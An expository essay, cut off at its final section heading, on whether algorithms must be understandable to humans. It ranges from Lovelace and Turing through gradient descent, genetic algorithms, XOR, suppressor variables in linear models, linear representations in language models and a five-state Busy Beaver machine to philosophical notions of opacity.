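# Must machine learning systems be understandable to humans? Unexplained results from neural networks and genetic algorithms

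## The claim, and how programs arise that nobody wrote

An algorithm is a finite set of exact rules that turns an input into an output, such as long multiplication or the routine a bank's computer uses to calculate interest. For most of the history of computing, anyone who wanted a machine to follow an algorithm had to think of the rules and write them down. In machine learning, people instead write a fairly short program that uses examples or scores to adjust a second program until the second one does the job. This process produces trained neural networks, as well as the programs and designs that genetic algorithms find. A neural network is a function built from layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear steps, and training sets the weights. A genetic algorithm searches by keeping the better-scoring candidates in a population and varying them through mutation and recombination. Both methods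 have produced things that worked well but that their makers could not explain, including an electronic circuit that the researcher Adrian Thompson evolved in the 1990s.

Results like these are hard to reconcile with the familiar argument that people write algorithms and algorithms run step by step, so people can understand them. The argument contains three claims, and any one of them could be false even if the other two are true.

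1. Algorithms are linear, in the loose sense that they run in a straight line from start to finish.
2. Algorithms are understandable: a person who reads the rules can come to know how the output arises.
3. Algorithms *must* be understandable.

The "must" is ambiguous. It can mean that an algorithm people cannot understand is impossible, because somebody had to think of it first. It can also mean that nobody should rely on such an algorithm. A single counterexample would refute the first claim but not the second, which is about how people ought to behave. The first claim depends heavily on the premise that people write algorithms.

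### Lovelace and Turing

Ada Lovelace wrote a well-known early version of the premise. In 1843 she published a translation of an article about the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed, and added long notes. In these, titled *Notes by the Translator*, she warned against exaggerated ideas of the machine. She wrote that it could not originate anything, then added, "It can do whatever we know how to order it to perform."

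Lovelace said that if we know how to order a thing, the engine can do it. People often repeat the remark with an added "only", which makes it mean that we must have known how to order whatever the engine does. She came close to saying this too when she denied that the engine originates anything, but she did not suppose that knowing the orders means knowing their results. She stressed that nobody need ever have worked a formula through before giving it to the engine, as long as somebody knew the series of operations. She noted that one could even invent laws arbitrarily and get numbers "which we might not otherwise have thought of obtaining", though she doubted that this would be of much practical use. She also granted that the punched cards carrying the instructions might give the engine wrong orders.

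Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, answered Ada Lovelace twice. His quick answer was that machines surprised him all the time, largely because he had been careless in calculating what they would do. The claim that a machine can never surprise anyone assumes that a person who has a fact in mind also has all its consequences in mind, a mistake Turing thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to. Elsewhere in the paper he described a small program on the Manchester computer, using 1,000 units of storage, that took one sixteen-figure number and returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict a new one. That challenge defeats only an outsider who sees nothing but the numbers going in and coming out, whereas Turing had set the program up himself and knew its rules.

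Turing's other answer challenges the premise. He guessed that a machine able to pass as human in typed conversation would need a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at his pace would need fifty years to write that much, if they discarded nothing. As a shortcut, he proposed writing a small program that simulates a child's mind and then teaching it. He compared this process to evolution, with the structure of the child machine corresponding to hereditary material, changes in it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection.

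In ordinary computing, Turing wrote, the aim is to have a clear mental picture of the machine's state at each moment. But the teacher of a learning machine "will often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to some extent to predict what the machine will do. Given this, he said, the view that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do "appears strange". In a footnote, he pointed out that Lovelace's own statement does not contain the word "only".

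Turing also addressed an apparent paradox: if a machine's rules completely determine how it will react, whatever happens to it, how can it change those rules by learning? He answered that the basic rules stay fixed while learning changes lesser, temporary ones, and he suggested a comparison with the Constitution of the United States. All this was more a forecast than a finding, since he had taught one child machine a few things, but by a method he considered too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

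### One step of each procedure

Gradient descent, the usual way of training a neural network, can be illustrated with a single weight. Suppose a function predicts the price of cloth by multiplying its length by a weight $w$, and the only recorded sale is 2 metres for 6 pounds. Training starts from an arbitrary value, say $w = 1$, so the function predicts 2 pounds, which is 4 pounds too low. A loss function turns this error into a number for training to reduce. Squared error, a common choice, gives $(2 - 6)^2 = 16$.

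The gradient is the slope of the loss as $w$ changes. Here it equals $2 \times 2 \times (2 - 6) = -16$: twice the length, times the error. The minus sign means that raising $w$ lowers the loss. In the notation of *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (2019), the update rule is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \cdot \nabla_{\theta} J(\theta_t, x, y)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $J$ for the loss, $x$ and $y$ for an input and its correct output, and $\eta$ for the learning rate, a small number that the programmer picks. With $\eta = 0.05$ the new weight is $1 - 0.05 \times (-16) = 1.8$. The function now predicts 3.60 pounds, and the loss has dropped from 16 to 5.76. A second step takes the weight to 2.28 and a third to 2.568. Each step closes two fifths of the remaining distance to 3.

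Nobody typed in the 3. That hardly matters here, because anyone can see that $w$ is the price per metre. In a network with millions of weights, the same rule adjusts all of them at once, each according to its own slope, which generally depends on the current values of other weights. Each weight settles at whatever value is useful in combination with the rest, and it need not correspond to anything a person has a name for.

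A genetic algorithm needs no slope, only a score. Take four strings of six bits, and think of each bit as a switch in some device. To keep the arithmetic easy, let the score be the number of 1s. In practice an experimenter would build or simulate each device and measure how well it works. One generation might go like this:

| Step | Strings, with scores |
|---|---|
| Starting population | 110110 (4), 001011 (3), 100100 (2), 010000 (1) |
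| Keep the best two | 110110 (4), 001011 (3) |
| Recombine them by swapping their last three bits | 110011 (4), 001110 (3) |
| Flip one random bit in each child | 111011 (5), 001010 (2) |
| Next generation: two parents, two children | 110110 (4), 001011 (3), 111011 (5), 001010 (2) |

The best score has gone from 4 to 5 and the average from 2.5 to 3.5. One of the two mutations helped and the other did damage, but the next round of selection will drop the damaged string. Turing expected an experimenter to do better than this, because a person who can trace the cause of a weakness can choose a change that will repair it. Nobody traces causes in the table. Gradient descent computes which direction is downhill, whereas mutation guesses. Still, the figure of −16 shows only the direction and steepness for one weight, not a reason that would make sense to a cloth merchant.

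### The procedure and the artefact

In these examples, "algorithm" can mean either the learning procedure or the learned artefact it produces. People wrote the procedure (the update rule with its loss function, or the cycle of scoring, keeping, recombining and mutating), and it fits on a page. The artefact here is the number 2.568 or the string 111011, and in practice may be a network with billions of weights. A trained network is also an algorithm by the definition above, since it is a finite set of exact rules for getting from input to output. The premise that people write algorithms therefore holds only for the procedure. Turing's unchanging rules correspond to the procedure, and his temporary rules to the artefact.

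The code that defines a neural network can be far smaller than the trained network. In *microgpt*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy presents a single file of 200 lines of plain Python that trains and runs a small GPT, the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT. He says the file contains the full algorithmic content, and that larger systems add only efficiency. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) note that a network that recognises objects in images can be defined in under 100 lines of code but has millions of weights after training. Lillicrap and Kording teach this code to students, who come to understand it, and can inspect every weight and intermediate value in the trained network. But they write that neither they nor anyone they know can say how it tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing to the weights and elementary operations. Such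 a system is opaque to them, meaning that they do not know its relevant workings even though they have full access to it.

Most of the extra material comes from the data, not the programmers. Lillicrap and Kording argue that the bulk of the information in a working network comes from the world, which is full of details that no short rule can summarize. In *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, the blogger SE Gyges makes a similar distinction. People understand the mathematics, the training code and the objective because somebody had to write them down, but nobody can read the training code and work out what poem the finished model will write. Gyges writes that gradient descent put the details there and "no person did it", so engineers end up reverse-engineering a system they made.

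None of this follows simply from something being a neural network. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra, a large language model from OpenAI, write out the weights of small networks directly, with no training and no way to run them. Its networks for a miniature version of the video game Breakout scored 514, 550 and 307 in three attempts. In the published network on which this work builds, only 815 of 20,486 weights were not zero. Two language models, working separately, translated the team's Breakout network back into ordinary Python without running it, and both translations chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The network follows a simple plan of working out where the ball will land and moving the paddle there.

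Handwritten digits went much worse. There Astra's networks got 49.6% right on average. A crude method that compares each image with the average picture of each digit got 82.0%, and a trained network of the same shape got 96.7%. This was a three-day project on very small networks, with one task of this fuzzier kind, so it cannot carry much weight alone. It does bear on something Lillicrap and Kording had proposed seven years earlier. A useful language for describing networks, they wrote, would let people construct powerful ones directly, without any learning procedure. For Breakout, where a few rules suffice, a language model has managed something like that. For digits, training still finds something that the attempt to write the weights down misses. (The author in both cases was itself a trained network, so even the readable weights did not come from a person.)

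### Mystery as a merit

Some people have seen it as an attraction, rather than a defect, that nobody wrote a program and nobody can say how it works. In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) reports a conversation with a man who had no technical background. The man asked whether Yudkowsky used neural networks in his work on AI, and Yudkowsky said emphatically that he did not. The man protested that they were wonderful: "They solve problems and we don't have any idea how they do it!" Yudkowsky adds that he has heard pieces of this conversation from professionals too.

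Yudkowsky first replies that ignorance is a fact about the observer's state of mind, not about the thing observed. A network classifies images equally well whether or not anybody knows how, so ignorance cannot be what makes it good. This seems plainly right, but it is a weaker argument against building opaque systems than it might seem, because by the same reasoning ignorance does not make a network perform any worse.

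The man now argues instead that intelligence is too difficult to understand, so people must find a way to build it without understanding it. Yudkowsky answers that even if they could, they would have no basis for predicting a good outcome. For all the builder knew, the AI "would go out and slaughter orphans". This second reply is about what the builder is entitled to expect, not whether the system works.

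Yudkowsky accepts that people could build an intelligence without understanding it. He lists five proposals: run neural networks on a computer as fast as the brain, wait for the internet to grow complex enough, type in a vast number of common-sense facts, copy a brain piece by piece from scans, or evolve an intelligence with enormous computing power. He concedes that the last two "will eventually work" given enough time and resources, though evolution might need a computer the size of the Moon. A reader named Jeff objected in the comments that Yudkowsky had made evolution too slow, because recombination speeds up a genetic algorithm in proportion to the square root of the length of the strings. Yudkowsky replied that his estimate came from how long evolution took on Earth, not from a calculation. Today's language models are neural networks trained on very large computers, so they resemble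 the first proposal more than either of the two he said would work.

Another commenter, whom Yudkowsky addresses as Robin, questioned whether there is always an insight to be had. He suggested that some systems may just be a mass of details, and that mastering them means mastering the details. Yudkowsky replied that whether a compact insight exists is a separate question from whether anyone is likely to find it in reasonable time. He also warned against mistaking "I do not know how this works" for "this cannot be known". Lillicrap and Kording suspect that what a network has learned will not compress into anything a person can grasp, but they allow that somebody may one day understand such a network, and suggest looking for a proof if nobody can.

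Yudkowsky concedes that people can build working systems they do not understand, even though he criticizes the practice. This settles one reading of "must". Whether to demand understanding anyway is still open, and the answer depends largely on his second reply. Turing had already allowed that a teacher who did not know how the machine worked inside might predict its behaviour to some extent, presumably from having watched it. If watching and testing can support predictions well enough, a builder could have grounds to trust a system without an explanation. Yudkowsky's reply holds only to the extent that watching and testing cannot support such predictions.

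## What "linear" means, and whether algorithms are linear

People who call an algorithm linear may mean that it is sequential, with steps that run one after another, that it is a linear function in the mathematical sense, or that it is modular, a chain of parts that a reader can study one at a time. Scaruffi (2018), in *Intelligence is not Artificial*, writes that it is relatively easy to figure out what a linear algorithm does, while a nonlinear one is largely inscrutable. How accurate this is depends on which meaning he intends.

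A function $f$ is linear if $f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y)$ for all inputs, and multiplying an input by a number multiplies the output by the same number. A shop bill without discounts works like this. The bill for two baskets together is the sum of the two separate bills, and anyone can read off what each item added. If the shop takes a tenth off bills above 50 pounds, the function stops being linear: two baskets of 30 pounds cost 60 pounds separately and 54 together. (Mathematicians use the word "affine" for a linear function plus a constant, such as $2x + 3$. In machine learning people usually call that linear too.)

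A program can be sequential without being modular or computing a linear function. For example, a program can start with a positive whole number, halve it if it is even or triple it and add 1 if it is odd, and repeat until it reaches 1, counting the steps. It takes 10 steps from 26, 111 from 27, and 18 from 28. If the step count were a linear function, the count for 27 would be the count for 26 plus the count for 1, which is 10 + 0. Both rules are simple, but studying them separately doesn't help much because the count depends on how they alternate.

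If "linear" means sequential, the claim that algorithms are linear is nearly always true, because a single processor can run any program one instruction at a time, including a trained neural network. Graphics chips do many of a network's multiplications at once, but doing them one at a time gives the same answer, apart from rounding. Being sequential has almost no bearing on whether a person can understand an algorithm. Lillicrap and Kording could follow every step in their image network and still not explain it. If "linear" means modular, the claim is false in general. The counting program is a counterexample, and so are some evolved circuits that are hard to divide into parts.

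### XOR and the nonlinear step

XOR, short for "exclusive or", takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. *The XOR Problem*, a chapter from a university course, describes it as the simplest function of this yes-or-no kind that a single-layer perceptron cannot compute. A single-layer perceptron is an early neural network that consists of a linear function and a threshold. It multiplies the inputs by weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, adds a constant $b$, and returns 1 if the result is above zero. To compute XOR it would have to meet four conditions:

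| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | XOR | What the weights must satisfy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | $b \le 0$ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | $w_1 + b > 0$ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | $w_2 + b > 0$ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | $w_1 + w_2 + b \le 0$ |

Adding the two ">" conditions gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2b > 0$, and adding the two "≤" conditions gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2b \le 0$. No numbers satisfy both, so no amount of training can give the perceptron weights that work. According to the same chapter, this result helped bring on a period of reduced funding and interest in neural networks from roughly 1969 to 1986.

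One extra layer removes the obstacle. Cavar (2017) points to a solution in a textbook by Goodfellow and colleagues that uses ReLU units. ReLU stands for "rectified linear unit", and it replaces any negative number with zero: $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. Two such units in a hidden layer, meaning a layer between input and output, are enough:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad y = h_1 - 2h_2$$

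| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Here $h_1$ counts how many inputs are on, and $h_2$ is 1 only when both are. The output is the count, minus 2 when both are on. *Breaking Through*, another chapter from the same course, explains that the hidden units transform the inputs into new coordinates in which a line can separate the classes. The four input pairs land on the points (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1), and the line $h_1 - 2h_2 = \frac{1}{2}$ separates (1, 0) from the other two points.

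The ReLU does all the work in this. Without it, $h_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $h_2 = x_1 + x_2 - 1$, so the output is $y = 2 - x_1 - x_2$, which is an ordinary linear function of the inputs and therefore fails. The same thing happens with any number of layers. If one layer computes $W_1 x + b_1$ and the next multiplies that by $W_2$ and adds $b_2$, the result is

$$W_2(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2 = (W_2 W_1)x + (W_2 b_1 + b_2)$$

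This is one layer with weights $W_2 W_1$. A hundred linear layers reduce to one layer in the same way, two at a time. A deep network therefore needs a nonlinear step between its layers to compute anything a single linear layer could not.

ReLU networks are still linear in pieces. *Neural Networks*, a set of course notes, describes how they divide the space of possible inputs into flat-sided regions, each with its own linear behaviour. If $s = x_1 + x_2$, the XOR network computes 0 where $s$ is below 0, $s$ where it lies between 0 and 1, and $2 - s$ above that. Anyone can read the weights within a region, but there may be too many regions to examine. Each hidden unit is either on or off, so $n$ units allow up to $2^n$ combinations, which for 300 units is a 91-digit number. *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) extends this picture to language models and proposes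 that concepts correspond to regions.

### Linear functions that mislead their readers

If Scaruffi means linear functions, his claim looks strong, because anyone can see what each input adds to the output. But that may not be what they want to know. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example from brain imaging. Researchers train linear classifiers on many channels of recordings, and they commonly treat the channels with large weights as the places where the brain activity of interest occurs.

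Suppose channel $x_1$ records the signal of interest $s$ plus a distractor $d$, such as the heartbeat, while channel $x_2$ records only the distractor:

$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d, \qquad x_1 - x_2 = s$$

If the signal is 1 and the distractor 4, channels $x_1$ and $x_2$ read 5 and 4. If the signal is 0 and the distractor 5, both channels read 5. Because $x_1$ reads 5 both times, it does not distinguish the two cases alone, but subtracting $x_2$ from $x_1$ gives the correct signal in each. The best linear rule therefore has weights 1 and −1. The weights are equally large even though $x_2$ contains no signal. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who relied on weights like these to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue and miss the right tissue.

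The weight on the empty channel can even be the larger one. In another of their examples, the two classes differ on average only in $x_1$. The correlation with the correct class is 0.83 for $x_1$ alone, 0.04 for $x_2$ alone, and 0.92 for the best combination, which gives $x_2$ twice the weight of $x_1$. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derive the general rule for this kind of problem:

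$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

where $c$ is the correlation between the noise in the two channels and $s_1$ and $s_2$ measure how much noise each contains. In the example, $c$ is about −0.77 and $s_1$ is about 2.6 times $s_2$, which gives the factor of 2. If the channels share no noise, $c$ is zero and the empty channel gets no weight, so the problem arises only when inputs are correlated. Kia, Vega Pons and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability of Multivariate Brain Maps in Linear Brain Decoding*, list high correlation among the usual reasons why such weights are hard to interpret in brain data.

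The weight of −1 accurately describes the rule, which subtracts $x_2$ and would do worse without it. But whether $x_2$ carries the signal is a fact about the data, which the rule does not contain. Haufe and colleagues' remedy is to multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of the inputs, which in this case gives each input's covariance with the output. If signal and distractor are independent, the covariance of $x_1$ with the output $s$ is the variance of $s$, and the covariance of $x_2$ with it is zero. This is easy to calculate, but somebody who had the complete algorithm and no recordings could not do it.

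Using fewer inputs does not reliably help. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) notes that a linear model with only a few nonzero weights may still need the suppressor to perform at its best. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) goes further and suggests that neuroscientists interpret the model's accuracy instead of its weights, even though people consider linear models readable.

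A linear model can also be too large to understand. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separates several meanings of "interpretable", one of which is that a person can work through every calculation in the model in reasonable time. A linear model with 10,000 inputs fails this test, because a single prediction would take about 14 hours at five seconds for each multiplication and addition. Lipton also points out that a weight is hard to interpret if its input is, and that linear models often need heavily engineered inputs to match the performance of deep networks, which tend to work on raw or lightly processed data.

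For example, a perceptron with a third input, $x_1 x_2$, can compute XOR using the linear function $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$. The complexity has moved from the function to the input. This is harmless with two switches, because "both are on" is easy to grasp, but an engineer may need thousands of such combinations, and products of many measurements rarely have a name. Even named inputs can have unstable weights. In Lipton's example, vaccination may be associated with a higher or lower risk of flu depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

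### Nonlinear algorithms that anyone can follow

Sorting is not linear. Sorting in ascending order turns (3, 1) into (1, 3) and leaves (1, 3) as it is, so the two outputs add up to (2, 6). The inputs add up to (4, 4), which sorting leaves unchanged, whereas a linear operation would turn it into (2, 6). Yet a common sorting routine is easy to understand. It goes through the list from left to right and inserts each new number into its place among the numbers it has already handled. After ten numbers, the first ten are in order, and after the last number, the whole list is. This explanation works even for a list of a million numbers, although nobody could check all the comparisons by hand.

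A short decision list is also nonlinear, but it is easy to understand. For example, a courier might refuse parcels over 30 kilograms, charge 20 pounds for other parcels going abroad, and charge 5 pounds for the rest. This is nonlinear because the price jumps between rules and the destination matters only for parcels within the weight limit. Lipton's warning about size applies here too. He thinks a long enough rule list or a deep enough decision tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network. The XOR network above supports his view, since it takes only two sentences to explain.

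Part of Scaruffi's claim is right. In a linear function, raising an input by 1 always has the same effect, whatever the other inputs are. In XOR, turning $x_2$ on raises the output if $x_1$ is off and lowers it if $x_1$ is on. Nonlinear functions allow interactions like this, and a large network can have an enormous number of them. Lipton grants that linear models have another advantage, since people can prove that training will arrive at a unique solution. These are good reasons to expect trouble from large nonlinear systems, but a nonlinear system isn't necessarily inscrutable.

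### Linear directions inside language models

A language model as a whole has to be nonlinear, but it could still store information linearly. At each layer, the model represents a word in its context as a list of numbers, called activations, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The linear representation hypothesis holds that concepts correspond to directions in this space. An early observation behind it was that, in models that assign each word a list of numbers, the step from "king" to "queen" is roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman". If the hypothesis were true in general, a researcher could read a concept off a network's activations by taking a weighted sum of them.

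*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects the evidence. Researchers often use a linear probe, a linear function trained to predict some fact from a network's activations. Such probes have recovered the latitude and longitude of places and the release dates of books. Another survey, *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), describes a probe that separates true statements from false ones across a range of topics. Researchers have also found many failures. One set of word representations scored 75% on a test of analogies like the one about kings and queens, but under 30% on a larger test. Other studies found directions for relations that are common in the training text, such as country and capital, but not for rarer ones, such as company and chief executive.

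Whether a probe succeeds can depend on how the researcher describes the concept. In a network trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes that classified stones as black or white were right only 62–75% of the time. Probes that classified them as "mine" or "yours" were right 99% of the time at the fourth of seven layers. The proof about XOR may explain the difference. A stone's colour depends on whether it is mine and on which colour I am playing. Changing either one switches the colour, so the colour is an XOR of the two, which a linear probe cannot compute. Someone who had tried only black and white might have concluded that the network did not store the board linearly.

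A successful probe shows that the information is there, but Lee and colleagues stress that the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes accordingly. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, increasing activation along a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge made the model write about the bridge.

The strong version of the hypothesis claims that every feature a network uses is a direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found a good counterexample. In the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the seven days of the week lie in order around a circle, and so do the twelve months. A circle suits the calendar because Sunday leads back to Monday, and it takes two coordinates:

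$$\text{circle}(\alpha) = \left[\cos\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7}\right]$$

where $\alpha$ is the number of the day. The coordinates are not two separate concepts that happen to sit side by side. If the cosine is 1, for instance, the sine has to be 0.

Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circle by asking questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 day questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 day questions and 10 month questions correctly, which is another reason not to assume that a model uses a circle because it has one. In Mistral and Llama, the researchers replaced the position on the circle with that of a different day and set everything else in the activations to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answers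 towards the new day almost as much as replacing the entire layer did.

This refutes the strong version if "linear" means that each concept gets a single line. Engels and colleagues say their circles are still linear in a wider sense, because each lies in a flat plane within the larger space. They found few such features that they could interpret, and they do not know whether that is because few exist. The weak version, that some features are directions, can be true however many circles are found. Lee and colleagues complain that this version is nearly impossible to refute, since a defender can always reply that a feature that isn't a direction was not among the "some". They want researchers to name the model, layer, feature and data whenever they make the claim. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise treats the linear representation hypothesis as a family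 of hypotheses.

Engels and colleagues had seen "very early on Monday" move towards Sunday on the circle and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in *Spokes, not a Ring* on three models, mainly Llama-3.1-8B. When they moved the activations around the circle at an early layer, the model's behaviour hardly changed near each day but changed quickly between days. Clock times shifted the position by at most 6.3 degrees, whereas neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of a similar size.

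They also had the model complete sentences like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving along the circle towards the next day had almost no effect on the hour it predicted. Moving the same distance off the circle, in the direction that separates late from early, changed the prediction by one to two hours. Part of the step-like pattern may come from the names of the days being separate words, since the pattern weakened, but did not disappear, when the researchers excluded those words from the output. The days still take up two dimensions, and Engels and colleagues' definition does not require the circle to be continuous. But it would be wrong to read the point halfway between Monday and Tuesday as the model's representation of midnight.

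## What it means to understand an algorithm, and what can be proved about the limits

Understanding an algorithm can mean being able to read its code, work through a run by hand, say what each part does, predict what it will do with a new input, or explain why it was built that way. Someone can have one of these abilities without the others, even when the program has only ten table entries.

### Five ways to understand one small machine

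The program is a Turing machine, an idealised kind of computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. It has an endless tape of cells, each containing 0 or 1, and a head that sits on one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of a few states, here A to E. At each step, the state and the digit under the head determine what the head writes, which way it moves, and which state comes next. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, give the full table for a machine that Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found in 1989:

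| State | If the cell contains 0 | If the cell contains 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | write 1, move left, go to C |
| B | write 1, move right, go to C | write 1, move right, stay in B |
| C | write 1, move right, go to D | write 0, move left, go to E |
| D | write 1, move left, go to A | write 1, move left, stay in D |
| E | stop | write 0, move left, go to A |

The machine starts in state A on a tape full of 0s. Anyone who has read the table has read the whole program.

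Working through it by hand is also easy at first. After 15 steps the tape contains a block of six 1s, and the head is back in state A on the 0 just to the left of the block. But the machine runs for 47,176,870 steps before it stops, which would take about seven and a half years at five seconds a step. It therefore fails Lipton's test of reasonable working time, which he calls "simulatability". He suggests there may be two kinds, one based on the size of a model and the other on the work needed to run it, because a decision tree can be enormous even though each decision follows a short path through it. Marxen and Buntrock's machine has the opposite combination, a tiny table and a very long run.

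Explaining what the parts do takes more work. State B moves the head right across any 1s until it reaches a 0, and D does the same leftwards. A, C and E can only be understood together, because they take turns as the head moves left across a row of 1s. A leaves its 1 unchanged, while C and E change theirs to 0s, so the machine goes through the row three 1s at a time.

Suppose the head is in state A just to the left of a block of $n$ 1s. The machine adds one 1 on the left and three on the right, turns round, and has $n + 3$ of them to walk over. If $n$ leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, so does $n + 3$. A and C then take the last two 1s, E lands on a 0, and the machine stops. Otherwise it fills in the gaps and ends up with a longer block. The length of the block changes like this:

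$$3k \to 5k + 6, \qquad 3k + 1 \to 5k + 9, \qquad 3k + 2 \to \text{stop}$$

Lipton calls a model decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats these levels as nested, so any model a person can simulate is also decomposable. This is true only if simulating a model includes understanding it as a whole. For example, if the machine starts just to the left of eight 1s, it stops after 24 steps. A person could work through those steps in two minutes without understanding why it stopped.

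With the rules for the block, fourteen short calculations are enough to predict the outcome of a run of 47 million steps. Starting from a blank tape, the lengths are 6, 16, 34, 64, 114, 196, 334, 564, 946, 1,584, 2,646, 4,416, 7,366 and 12,284. The last of these leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, so the machine stops. The same rules work for other starting tapes. For example, a block of nine grows to 21 and then to 41, where the machine stops.

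*Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) measured understanding partly through prediction. People in its survey answered multiple-choice questions about a formula's output and how it behaves when one variable changes. These are sensible tests, but a person can get the output right by doing the arithmetic without understanding the formula.

Nobody designed the machine to work in threes. Marxen and Buntrock were looking for a five-state machine that runs as long as possible before stopping, and this was the best they found.

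### The learning rule as the explanation

Lillicrap and Kording think that facts like this, about how a system came into being, may be the best explanation currently available for a trained neural network. They argue that, so far, people have felt they meaningfully understood something only once they had a compact description of it. A player who follows three rules will never lose at noughts and crosses, although there are 255,168 possible games. Nobody has found a comparably short set of rules for Go. Whatever small set a player starts with, the remaining rules would still improve their play a great deal, and writers of instruction books have largely failed to condense the game.

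The architecture, objective and learning rule of a Go network can be described briefly, and Lillicrap and Kording consider them more useful than the weights. Someone who knows them can build variants for other problems, whereas the trained weights are of little use beyond the task the network already does.

Lillicrap and Kording consider an objection from physics. Nobody can list the position of every atom in a gas, but temperature and pressure describe the gas compactly and allow accurate predictions, so networks and brains might have a similar middle level of description. They reply that atoms in a gas are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past, while each cell in a brain may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. They allow that rough middle-level descriptions could be useful, but doubt that one could perform a brain task as complicated as recognising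 objects.

Marxen and Buntrock's machine has an even shorter explanation of the kind that Lillicrap and Kording favour: it runs the longest of all five-state machines that stop. This picks out exactly one machine, but somebody could know it without suspecting that A, C and E take turns. The objective and the search explain why people ended up with this machine and not another, but they don't explain how it works. In this case, how it works can also be explained compactly. For large networks, people may have to make do with an explanation of why they ended up with a particular network, but they should not mistake that for an explanation of how it works.

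### Opaque to whom

In *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods*, the philosopher Paul Humphreys (2009) defined opacity relative to a person and a time. A process is epistemically opaque to someone at a given moment if they do not know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly the parts that affect what anyone can learn from it. Opacity in this sense can go away as the person learns more. For example, the five-state machine is opaque to most people who have only seen its table, and less so once they know about the threes.

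Humphreys also defined a stronger notion, by which a process is essentially opaque to somebody if a being of their kind could not possibly know all the relevant elements. Nobody could follow 47 million steps one by one, so the run is essentially opaque to humans if every step is relevant. If the question is only why the machine stops, very few steps are relevant and people can know them all. It therefore makes little sense to call a system opaque without specifying a question.

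Jenna Burrell (2016), in *How the Machine "Thinks"*, distinguished three sources of opacity. Companies and governments keep algorithms secret, most people cannot read code, and machine learning at scale does not work the way humans reason. Publishing the algorithms would address the secrecy, and education would help people who cannot read code. Neither would make the image network that Lillicrap and Kording describe much easier to understand, because they already have all its weights and know how to read them.

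Kathleen Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguished three kinds of transparency: knowing how an algorithm works as a whole, how the code carries it out, and what happened when a particular computer ran it on particular data. For the five-state machine, these mean knowing the rules for the block, the table, and the history of one run. If a memory fault changed a single cell during the run, the computer might report the wrong number of steps, and nobody could discover the error by studying the rules or the table.

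Writers on machine learning have not agreed on terms. Lipton's third level, algorithmic transparency, concerns the learning procedure, for instance whether people can prove that training will succeed on new data. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) follows Lipton's division but applies this term to models whose mathematical steps from input to output can be examined. A neural network with published weights would seem to qualify, even if no one could say much about it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers who study the internals of language models have also reached little consensus on a framework.

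### What no program can decide about all programs

Humphreys's essential opacity depends on what human beings are like. Mathematicians have also proved that no mechanical method, whether a person or a machine carries it out, can answer certain questions for every program.

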